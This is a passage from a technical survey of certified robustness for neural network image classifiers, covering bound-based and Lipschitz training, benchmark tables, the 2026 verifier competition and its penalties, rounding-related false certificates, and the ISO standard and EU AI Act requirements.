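Ordinary training lowers the loss at the training inputs but does not make the network easy to analyse. Many units are then unstable over the perturbation set, so an exact search has too many cases to cover, and the errors of faster bounds build up from layer to layer. According to Li and colleagues, verifiers on such networks either run for a long time or return trivial bounds.

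Adversarial training alone does not make a network certifiable. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples with an l-infinity radius of 2/255. It classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They put its certified accuracy at about zero. If the ten images were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of certifiable images would be 26%, which is still far below 72.4%.

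### Training on interval bounds

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation set. For each rival label k, let m(k) be a lower bound, over the whole set, on the true label's score minus the score of k. The loss for one training image is

bound loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m(k))),

where the sum runs over the rival labels. With the gaps at the unaltered image in place of m(k), this is the usual cross-entropy loss. If every m(k) is positive, the bounds prove that the network labels the whole set correctly, so lowering the loss makes the proof more likely to succeed.

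For example, suppose there are two labels and the true label's score is 2 higher than the other's on the unaltered image. An attack reduces this lead to 1, and interval bounds prove only that it stays above −20. The ordinary loss is 0.13, the loss under attack is 0.31 and the bound loss is 20.

Bounds this loose are normal early in training. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.03, it makes the intervals 30 times as wide. Even if the ReLU units then cut off half of each interval, four such layers widen them by a factor of about 50,000.

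Gowal and colleagues, who introduced this kind of training in 2018, therefore increased the radius gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives the loss as κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the bound loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0 as the radius grows. Later work shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that make the intervals grow more slowly.

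The schedule can also depend on training progress. *BernBRS* (2026) starts at a tenth of the target radius. After each epoch it multiplies the radius by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise, so one decrease undoes one increase. Reaching the target takes at least 11 epochs. The rule uses certified accuracy on 2,000 test images, so the final accuracy on those images is a slightly optimistic estimate, although the certificates remain valid.

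### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on interval bounds alone gives certifiable but inaccurate networks. Newer methods mix in adversarial examples:

- SABR finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only over a small box around it.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(bound loss).

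The weight α can be very small. In the example above, α = 0.01 gives a total of 0.51, and the bound loss still contributes 0.2 of it.

None of these losses is a true upper bound, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a separate sound verifier checks the finished network, and its proofs hold however the network was trained.

Melis and colleagues change the attack part of the loss. Their method, AD-CERT, uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the label probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher is a network of the same design that has already gone through adversarial training. AD-CERT minimises

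(1 − α)·KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α·(bound loss),

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An ordinary loss under attack keeps falling as the true label's lead grows, so it pushes for ever larger leads. A teacher sets a finite target instead. If it gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student should have a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

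The student has to be trained on attacked images. Melis and colleagues tested distillation without the bound loss on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. A student trained to match the teacher only on original images reached 30.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.6% for one trained to match it on attacked images.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Training methods based on interval bounds currently give the best results for standard ReLU networks, even though these bounds are among the loosest available and tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, uses tighter linear bounds early in training but moves to interval bounds as the radius grows.

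Melis and colleagues cite two explanations, one of which comes from Jovanović and colleagues. They attribute the effect to optimisation, because tighter bounds can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly. For instance, a common rule for linear relaxation gives an unstable unit's lower bound a slope of 1 if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise. Take relu(x + b) with x between −1 and 1. If b is just below 0, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If b is just above 0, the slope is 1 and the lower bound drops to about −1. The interval bound stays at 0 in both cases, so gradient descent can follow it more easily.

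Mao and colleagues found that training a network on interval bounds makes those bounds tighter. Interval bounds are loose when the contributions of different units cancel, as in the earlier example relu(x + 1) − relu(x) + 0.5, and training on the bounds discourages such cancellation. The network becomes easier to verify but loses some useful functions, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

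Both explanations may be right, but they apply only to training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that complete verifiers still benefit from tighter bounds. A verifier does not change the weights, so it does not matter if a bound is highly sensitive to them.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. Suppose that moving the input by an l2 distance r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second-highest score.

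For the label to change, some rival has to catch up with the winner. If the winner's score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, then a + b must be at least M. The score vector moves by at least √(a² + b²), which is smallest when a = b = M/2 and then equals M/√2. The input must therefore move by at least

certified radius = M/(√2·L).

With a margin M of 0.5 and L = 1, each score must move by 0.25, and the radius is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.354. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the result for other distances. In l-infinity, the winner's score can fall by L·r while the rival's rises by L·r, so the radius is M/(2L), or 0.25 in this example.

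Once L is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network and no sampling. Every standard ReLU network has a finite L, but the simple bound on it, the product of the layers' constants, can be very large. If each of 20 layers can double distances, the product is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness without a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

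Designers usually give every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. For a linear layer, this means that its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, are a popular choice because layers that shrink distances would also shrink the margin. There are three main ways to obtain them:

- **A penalty.** The training loss includes a term that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the layer's constant may exceed 1.
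- **A formula.** Training adjusts unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. The exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal, for example. For a 2 by 2 matrix θ, it is a rotation, and training simply adjusts the angle.
- **Restricted steps.** Training starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step. *LipNeXt* approximates these rotations with a few terms of a series to save time, and removes the accumulated error after each epoch.

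Because ReLU erases differences between negative values, many designs replace it with a function that sorts pairs of values or takes absolute values. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input together. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A known Lipschitz constant does not produce large margins by itself, so the training loss has to reward them. One choice is max(0, √2·L·ε − M), where L is the Lipschitz constant, ε is the l2 radius to certify, and M is the margin, meaning the true label's score minus the highest other score. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255 (about 0.14), a common radius, this loss is zero once the margin reaches 0.2.

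### The best results so far

The table gives results from 2025 and 2026. Melis and colleagues report the l-infinity figures. These include figures for MTL-IBP, taken from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, and for CC-DIST, the distillation method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The l2 figures come from *LipNeXt*, which also lists BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. "Generated data" means training included extra images from a diffusion model.

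| Dataset | Distance and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | not given |
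| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.78% | 27.88% | not given |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | not given |
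| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | 92.7% | 81.7% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, generated data | 92.7% | 55.8% | not given |
| TinyImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | not given |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not given |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | not given |

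The l2 and l-infinity rows are for different guarantees. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255. LipNeXt therefore certifies 55.8% of images at an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255, while AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at 2/255, even though LipNeXt had extra data. Conversely, AD-CERT's certificates at 2/255 guarantee an l2 radius of only 0.008.

On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues achieved with smoothing in 2019. But LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic, and each requires one run of the network instead of 100,000.

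### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing the l-infinity methods in the table is reasonable because they all use ReLU networks. But AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by only 0.48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, or about 48 images in 10,000. At 8/255 the lead is 0.32 points, while AD-CERT's own result varies by 0.24 points between two of the paper's experiments. The verifiers may also differ, since Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, whereas Kaulen and colleagues report that related work used Oval or MN-BaB.

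Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods with the same teacher, software and verifier. AD-CERT certified 65.2% at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.8%. This removes several differences between the setups, but both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST reached 64.6% in its original setup, so we would not read the 5.4-point gap as a measure of how much better AD-CERT is. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

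At 8/255, SortNet, a 2022 network with a bounded l-infinity Lipschitz constant, outperforms every network in the table, with a clean accuracy of 54.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%. AutoAttack reduces AD-CERT's accuracy to 36.7%, so even a perfect verifier could not bring its certified accuracy up to SortNet's. Melis and colleagues claim the best result only among ReLU networks. At the other radii they tested, SortNet has a lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT.

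LipNeXt's lead over earlier networks depends on model size and training data. The version in the table has 256 million parameters, whereas BRONet has 68 million. With 64 million, LipNeXt certifies 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, only 0.6 points more than BRONet, though its lead grows to 3.4 points at 108/255. On ImageNet at 36/255, *LipNeXt* claims a gain of 3% over prior work. But the best earlier network, BRONet with generated data, certifies 40.7%, only 0.5 points less than LipNeXt. In that comparison, LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters but used no generated data.

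Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by single results, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran an automated search over each method's settings and kept the Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. The search often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, so earlier comparisons partly reflected how well each method was tuned. Across the whole front, recent progress was smaller than researchers had claimed, especially at larger radii. No method was best across the whole front, though SABR was generally better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results.

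### Does certifiability cost accuracy?

At present, training a network to be certifiable usually lowers its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is 9.5 percentage points lower than its adversarially trained teacher's at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. On MNIST the difference is less than one point.

Some of the loss of accuracy came from the training methods, however. Training with interval bounds alone gives 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and AD-CERT raises both by at least nine points. Melis and colleagues also varied the weight α of the bound loss on TinyImageNet. As they reduced it, both clean and certified accuracy rose at first. A trade-off appeared only below a certain weight, where clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy collapsed.

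More data can also improve both clean and certified accuracy. Without generated images in the training set, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, the larger model reached 88.2% clean and 54.9% certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

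Irreducible label noise does not necessarily make the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy unavoidable. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some labels wrong. But if a fixed share of labels is wrong at random, this limits both accuracies equally, so the noise would need more structure to create a conflict between them.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x has label 1 with probability x. The most accurate classifier switches labels at 1/2 and is right 75% of the time. At radius ε, the inputs within ε of the switch are not robust, so its robust accuracy is

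1 − (1/2 + ε)².

At ε = 0.1, the most accurate classifier has a robust accuracy of 64%, and no other classifier does better. Noise has lowered the highest achievable robust accuracy, but it has not created a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A trade-off appears only above ε ≈ 0.207, where a classifier that always returns label 1 has higher robust accuracy, at 50%, but a clean accuracy of only 50%.

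The argument shows that some accuracy must be lost at large enough radii, but it does not explain the losses in the table, because label noise limits every classifier on the same data, certifiable or not. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy, achieved by a network trained on 300 million generated images. Unless attacks miss a great many adversarial examples, the limit set by label noise is far above SortNet's 40.4%.

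### The gap between certificates and attacks

For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is 65.1% and AutoAttack accuracy is 68.4%. Both the attack and the certification fail on the 3.3% of images that make up the difference. These images may be robust but hard to certify, or they may have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

Only further work on the undecided images can show how many are undecided because of weak proofs and how many because of a weak attack. For one MNIST network trained to be certifiable, exact results from Tjeng and colleagues imply that weak proofs accounted for 84% of the earlier gap and a weak attack for the rest.

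That split may not hold for other networks. The adversarially trained teacher on CIFAR-10 had 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but almost no certificates. Weak proofs probably explain much of this gap, since Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for some small networks trained only against attacks. But nobody has determined whether the teacher is robust on the undecided images, and Athalye and colleagues showed that attack results can be badly misleading.

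The table gives no accuracy under attack for LipNeXt, so the size of the gap is unknown. The formula M/(√2·L) assumes that the scores change as fast as L allows, in the worst direction, all the way to the boundary. A real network's scores may change more slowly, which would make the true radius larger.

A network with a small gap is not necessarily accurate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's gap is only 0.9 points, but its accuracy under attack is 5.3 points lower than its teacher's. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have no gap, but its clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack would all be 10%.

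## Competitions and audits of the certifying software

Programs that prove robustness may contain bugs. These verifiers combine bound propagation, search, optimisation solvers and GPU code, and an error in any part can make a tool unsound even if the published method is sound.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report on the 2026 edition, in which the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Several organisers entered their own tools, but the result files and scoring scripts are public.

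Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In many problems, the property is robustness at one input. A tool can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and must supply a counterexample with "violated".

A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark (a set of related problems) so that the best tool got 100, and counted negative totals as zero. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so a tool that guesses still gains on average if more than 15/16 (about 94%) of its guesses are right. The penalty therefore deters careless guessing more than it deters unsound methods that are usually correct.

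The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The table shows the top five tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth. The last four columns give the share of problems solved, in total and by kind of network. "Other" includes vision transformers and networks with sigmoid or trigonometric functions.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | All problems | Fully connected | Convolutional or mixed | Other |
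|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 87.3% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 98.3% | 87.7% | 83.5% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 95.5% | 67.3% | 57.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 91.0% | 75.1% | 49.4% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 78.9% | 50.5% | 20.8% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 71.8% | 27.5% | 9.3% |

The top three finished in the same order in a smaller track of 245 problems. SuperSimple solved almost half of the main problems by running one attack and then linear relaxation without branching.

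These shares describe only the problems that people proposed, almost a third of which concern small text classifiers with 128 hidden units. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those on vision transformers with about 70,000.

One new benchmark uses six networks trained to be certifiable. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 5% of the runs timed out, but 14% did for one CIFAR-10 network. The benchmark samples 60 of these images, with extra weight on the hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them in the competition.

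### The penalised answers

Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties, all in the main track.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on text classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Text classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Text classifiers (54), malware detection (2), aircraft collision avoidance (1), control systems (1) |
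| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Shifted digit images (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

This count includes two kinds of error. A tool may have returned "holds" for a property that fails, which is a false certificate, or "violated" with a missing or invalid counterexample, which would not lead anyone to trust a fragile network. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN was almost certainly for a rejected counterexample too, because no other tool solved that problem, and the rules penalise "holds" only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. For the remaining tools, the published counts do not separate the two errors.

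The penalties affected the ranking unevenly. On the text classifiers, nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 correct answers and lost 8,100 for 54 wrong ones, which left it with a score of 2.9 out of 100. NeuralSAT's points total fell below zero on two benchmarks, so it scored zero on both, but it still finished fourth overall.

### Why agreement is not proof

For most of the problems, nobody knows the right answer independently of the tools. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, the organisers credit every answer of "holds". A false certificate is therefore penalised only if some competitor finds a valid counterexample.

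This matters most when one tool reports far more proofs than the others. ACT returned "holds" on all 200 vision transformer problems and received full credit, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or it may be unsound on them. We would not count the extra 77 as proofs until someone checks them.

SobolBox shows that an unsound method can score well. It searches for a network's extreme outputs by sampling and local optimisation, and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". It still got full marks on two benchmarks, with 79 credited "holds" answers and no penalty. On the image generation benchmark, the organisers credited it with nine such answers, more than any other tool, and penalised it twice.

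Agreement between several tools is stronger evidence than one tool's answer, but the tools are not independent. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use the auto_LiRPA library, n2v is a successor to NNV from the same group, and six of the thirteen tools can call Gurobi, a commercial solver. An error in a shared component could lead every tool that uses it to the same wrong answer.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some programs, such as NNV and SuperSimple, search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if the search fails. A problem whose counterexample is easy to find therefore never reaches the part of the program that issues certificates. Testing that part requires non-robust inputs whose counterexamples are hard to find.

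### What counts as a counterexample

Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, because verifiers and networks both round their results. This changes the problem being solved, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. For example, suppose the property is that the gap between two scores, 0.1 − x, stays positive for every x from 0 to 0.09999. The property holds, since the gap never falls below 0.00001. But with a tolerance on the range, a tool could refute it using x = 0.1, which is only 0.00001 outside the range and brings the gap to zero.

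Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of standard software and check the outputs against the property. An exact violation overturns every "holds" answer to that problem. If the outputs violate the property only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. In the example, x = 0.09999 would be a counterexample of this second kind.

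Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for all 50 answers, 34 "holds" and 16 "violated". Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 "violated" answers, so both answers must have earned points on at least one problem.

Under the rule, proofs about real numbers are also judged by the results of rounded arithmetic. The earlier score relu(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ − 0.5 is positive in real arithmetic but negative in 32-bit software, so a tool that correctly proved it positive over the real numbers would lose 150 points. This penalty is appropriate for a user who intends to run the network.

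### Test suites with known answers

SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The 2026 version had 60 problems on two networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13, PyRAT 7, and CORA and SuperSimple none. The α,β-CROWN result deserves less weight than the others because its team designed and proposed the benchmark.

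CORA's search found none of the 45 counterexamples, but CORA never declared any of those problems safe. If they were a random sample of problems with counterexamples, its rate of false certificates on such problems would be below 6.4% at 95% confidence. The time limit may have prevented some false certificates, because a tool that runs out of time makes no claim.

The correct answers in the SAT ReLU benchmark come from 3-SAT problems, which are translated into networks as in the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues. A second output rules out input values other than 0 and 1. Fifty of the 100 problems have a solution, which is a counterexample to the stated property, and fifty do not. Four tools solved all 100. Every penalty on this benchmark, including SuperSimple's 14, was for a problem that has a solution.

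ReluSplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. This makes the problem harder, but the answer to the original problem still applies, so if that answer was wrong, it is wrong for the new problem too. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of the benchmark's problems, and PyRAT solved 78%.

The competition still treats a problem as robust when no tool refutes it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, and avoid it by building networks that are robust by design. They also say that the competition settles numerical disagreements by majority vote, but the 2026 rules rely on valid counterexamples instead. Their suite, VeriStress-GT, contains recipes for ReLU, convolutional, attention and polynomial networks, each with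 settings that make the problem harder without changing the answer.

One recipe uses pairs of units that receive the same signal s but have different offsets. The true label's score is

Γ + average over the pairs of [relu(s + b) − relu(s + c)], with b > c,

and every other label scores zero. Because relu never decreases, each bracket is at least zero, so the score is at least Γ and the network is robust for any positive Γ.

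A verifier that treats the two units in a pair separately has trouble with this. If b = 0.1, c = 0 and s is between −1 and 1, the bracket is never negative, but the best linear relaxation of the separate units gives a lower bound of −0.45. With Γ = 0.2, the bound on the score is −0.25, so the proof fails. Splitting the second unit of a pair removes that pair's error. But if there are 100 pairs whose signals vary independently, a verifier that relies on such splits needs at least 46 splits along every branch, or about 7 × 10¹³ subproblems. A constraint that links the two units in each pair would solve the problem at once.

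Other recipes target different weaknesses. One begins with a layer that returns the same value for every permitted input, so the rest of the network can be any size. In exact arithmetic, even interval bounds immediately prove such a network robust, so a failure suggests a fault in the software rather than the method. Another recipe computes a network's exact robust radius with a mixed-integer solver and sets the test radius just below it. Its labels depend on the solver's rounding, so we trust them slightly less than those from the other recipes.

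Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on the suite and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. But a robust instance cannot expose a false certificate, because a tool that always answered "robust" would be correct on it. Robust instances can reveal that a tool is too weak to find a proof or that it reports a violation where none exists. Planted counterexamples are a better test for false certificates.

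### Rounding in the certificate

Even a program without bugs can issue a false certificate if it ignores rounding. For a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and an input with a score of 1, the certified l2 radius is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round √2 to 1.41 and return 1/1.41 ≈ 0.709. An adversarial example at distance 0.708 would then lie inside the certified radius. Real computers keep about 7 or 16 digits, so the error is smaller but still present.

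Jin and colleagues searched systematically for such examples, using ordinary classifiers and unaltered inputs. When they measured distances with standard software, they found adversarial examples inside the computed radius for more than 50% of random linear classifiers. The success rate was up to 23% for a linear classifier of MNIST digits and up to 15% for a neural network whose radii came from a leading verifier. When they required the true distance to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

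Many of these violations would not matter in practice. An adversarial example whose distance differs from the true radius only in the 13th decimal place refutes the guarantee without making the classifier noticeably less safe. But Jin and colleagues exploited rounding errors that ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the model and the data, so subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable fix. They could still break some certificates after reducing the radius by 0.1.

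One recommended safeguard against rounding errors is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. It replaces each number with a lower limit, which is always rounded down, and an upper limit, which is always rounded up. In the three-digit example, the program would round √2 up to 1.42 and the quotient down to 0.704, which is below the true radius. The program has to compute two limits for each number, and the gap between them grows over long calculations, so some radii are smaller than necessary.

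### Rounding in the deployed network

Outward rounding makes the certificate correct for the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network rounds too, and its result can depend on the order of operations. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, so

(1000 + 4) − 1000 − 2 = −2, while (1000 − 1000) + 4 − 2 = 2.

If the sign of this score determines the label, changing only the order of the additions changes the label. Different hardware and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and when many processors split a sum, the order may vary from run to run.

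Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, modified an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy to make five networks that behave normally in some computing environments and mislabel almost every image in others. One kept its 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11% in 32-bit. Another was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when the same processor handled ten at a time.

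Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten issued false certificates for the precision-sensitive networks they were tested on. For the three networks sensitive to the order of operations, none missed the problem in the easiest, six missed it in the second, and all ten missed it in the hardest. The last result is the least worrying, because the problem in the hardest network did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should cover every possible order anyway, since users can rarely list the orders their systems use.

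These networks were built to deceive, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often an honestly trained network behaves differently from what was proved about it. The result matters to users who do not trust the supplier. A sound proof rules out a hidden trigger in the input but not one in the computing environment.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the environment always uses one order of operations and the verifier follows the same order with the same precision and rounding. This restricts the user to one set-up, and any change of hardware or library may require a new proof. They do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

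They expect verification without strong assumptions about the environment to be prohibitively expensive. We think that is too pessimistic for users who can accept looser bounds. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum of n numbers, whatever the order of the additions:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)·u·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier could widen the range of every sum by this amount. For 3,072 terms, the allowance is about 0.02% of the total of their absolute values. The user would still have to know the lowest precision in use, and the bound does not cover libraries that speed up convolutions by rearranging the multiplications as well. In pure 16-bit arithmetic, the allowance for 3,072 terms would be 150%, and the verifier would certify almost nothing.

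### Checkable proofs and verified certifiers

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" answer usually comes with no evidence. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply a proof with a "holds" answer as a long-term goal. NeuralSAT's developers, among others, have worked on generating and checking such proofs.

For example, a proof log for the earlier proof that relu(x) − 0.5x + 0.25 stays positive for x between −1 and 1 would record the split at zero and the multiplier of 0.5 that gives each half its lower bound of 0.25.

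A separate program, the checker, confirms that the two halves cover the whole range, that the multipliers are not negative, and that both bounds are positive. It can do this with exact fractions, in which case a badly rounded multiplier from the verifier at worst makes the checker reject the proof.

The user then has to trust only the checker, which can be much shorter than the verifier. This would be useful for a tool such as Vibecheck, whose developers generated its code with an AI programming assistant over two months. Vibecheck received no penalties, but as we have seen, that is weak evidence that a verifier is correct. The drawback is the size of the log, which needs an entry for every subproblem that the search closes. The earlier example with 100 pairs of units would need about 7 × 10¹³ entries.

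ACT uses a check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values with the ranges it has computed. A value outside its range proves that the range is wrong, but the check misses any bug that no sample exposes.

One can also prove the certifier itself correct, using a proof that a computer checks. This is most practical for short programs. The Lipschitz certificate is a good candidate because, once the Lipschitz constant is known, each radius takes only a subtraction and a division. The proof would also have to cover the calculation of that constant. If rounding left each of 20 layers with a constant of 1.0001 instead of 1, their product would be about 1.002, and a certifier that assumed 1 would overstate every radius by 0.2%.

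Proving a verifier correct takes effort and makes the verifier harder to change. A verifier that gains new search methods every year would need new proofs each time, whereas a proof checker can stay the same as long as the log format does. The guarantee also depends on the specification. If the specification describes the network in real numbers, someone still has to bound the rounding error in the scores that the deployed network computes.

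## Standards, provider-supplied proofs and applied cases

Most users never run a verifier. They depend on what standards and laws require of suppliers and on the evidence suppliers choose to provide.

### What the standard and the law require

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is the international standard on proofs of robustness. It covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a property or finding a counterexample. According to its introduction, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving this requires formal analysis.

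The standard uses "stability" for the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Anyone proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property and specify the inputs and outputs it covers. The property has to hold throughout the specified domain, so passing a test set is not enough. Two networks can be compared only on the same task, domain and objective, so certified accuracy in l2 cannot be compared with certified accuracy in l-infinity.

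ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, so these rules apply only to people who choose to follow the standard. The clauses on stability set no minimum radius or minimum share of certified inputs, so a supplier could satisfy them with a correct proof at a radius too small to protect anyone.

The European Union's AI Act is binding but less specific about evidence. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, the supplier's technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require it to declare a robust accuracy or a radius, and does not mention mathematical proof.

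Neither text therefore obliges a supplier to provide a certificate. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no question on whether the supplier has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A supplier could answer yes even if its network had no certified inputs. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act and want their analysis to inform the standards and benchmarks that will spell out what it requires.

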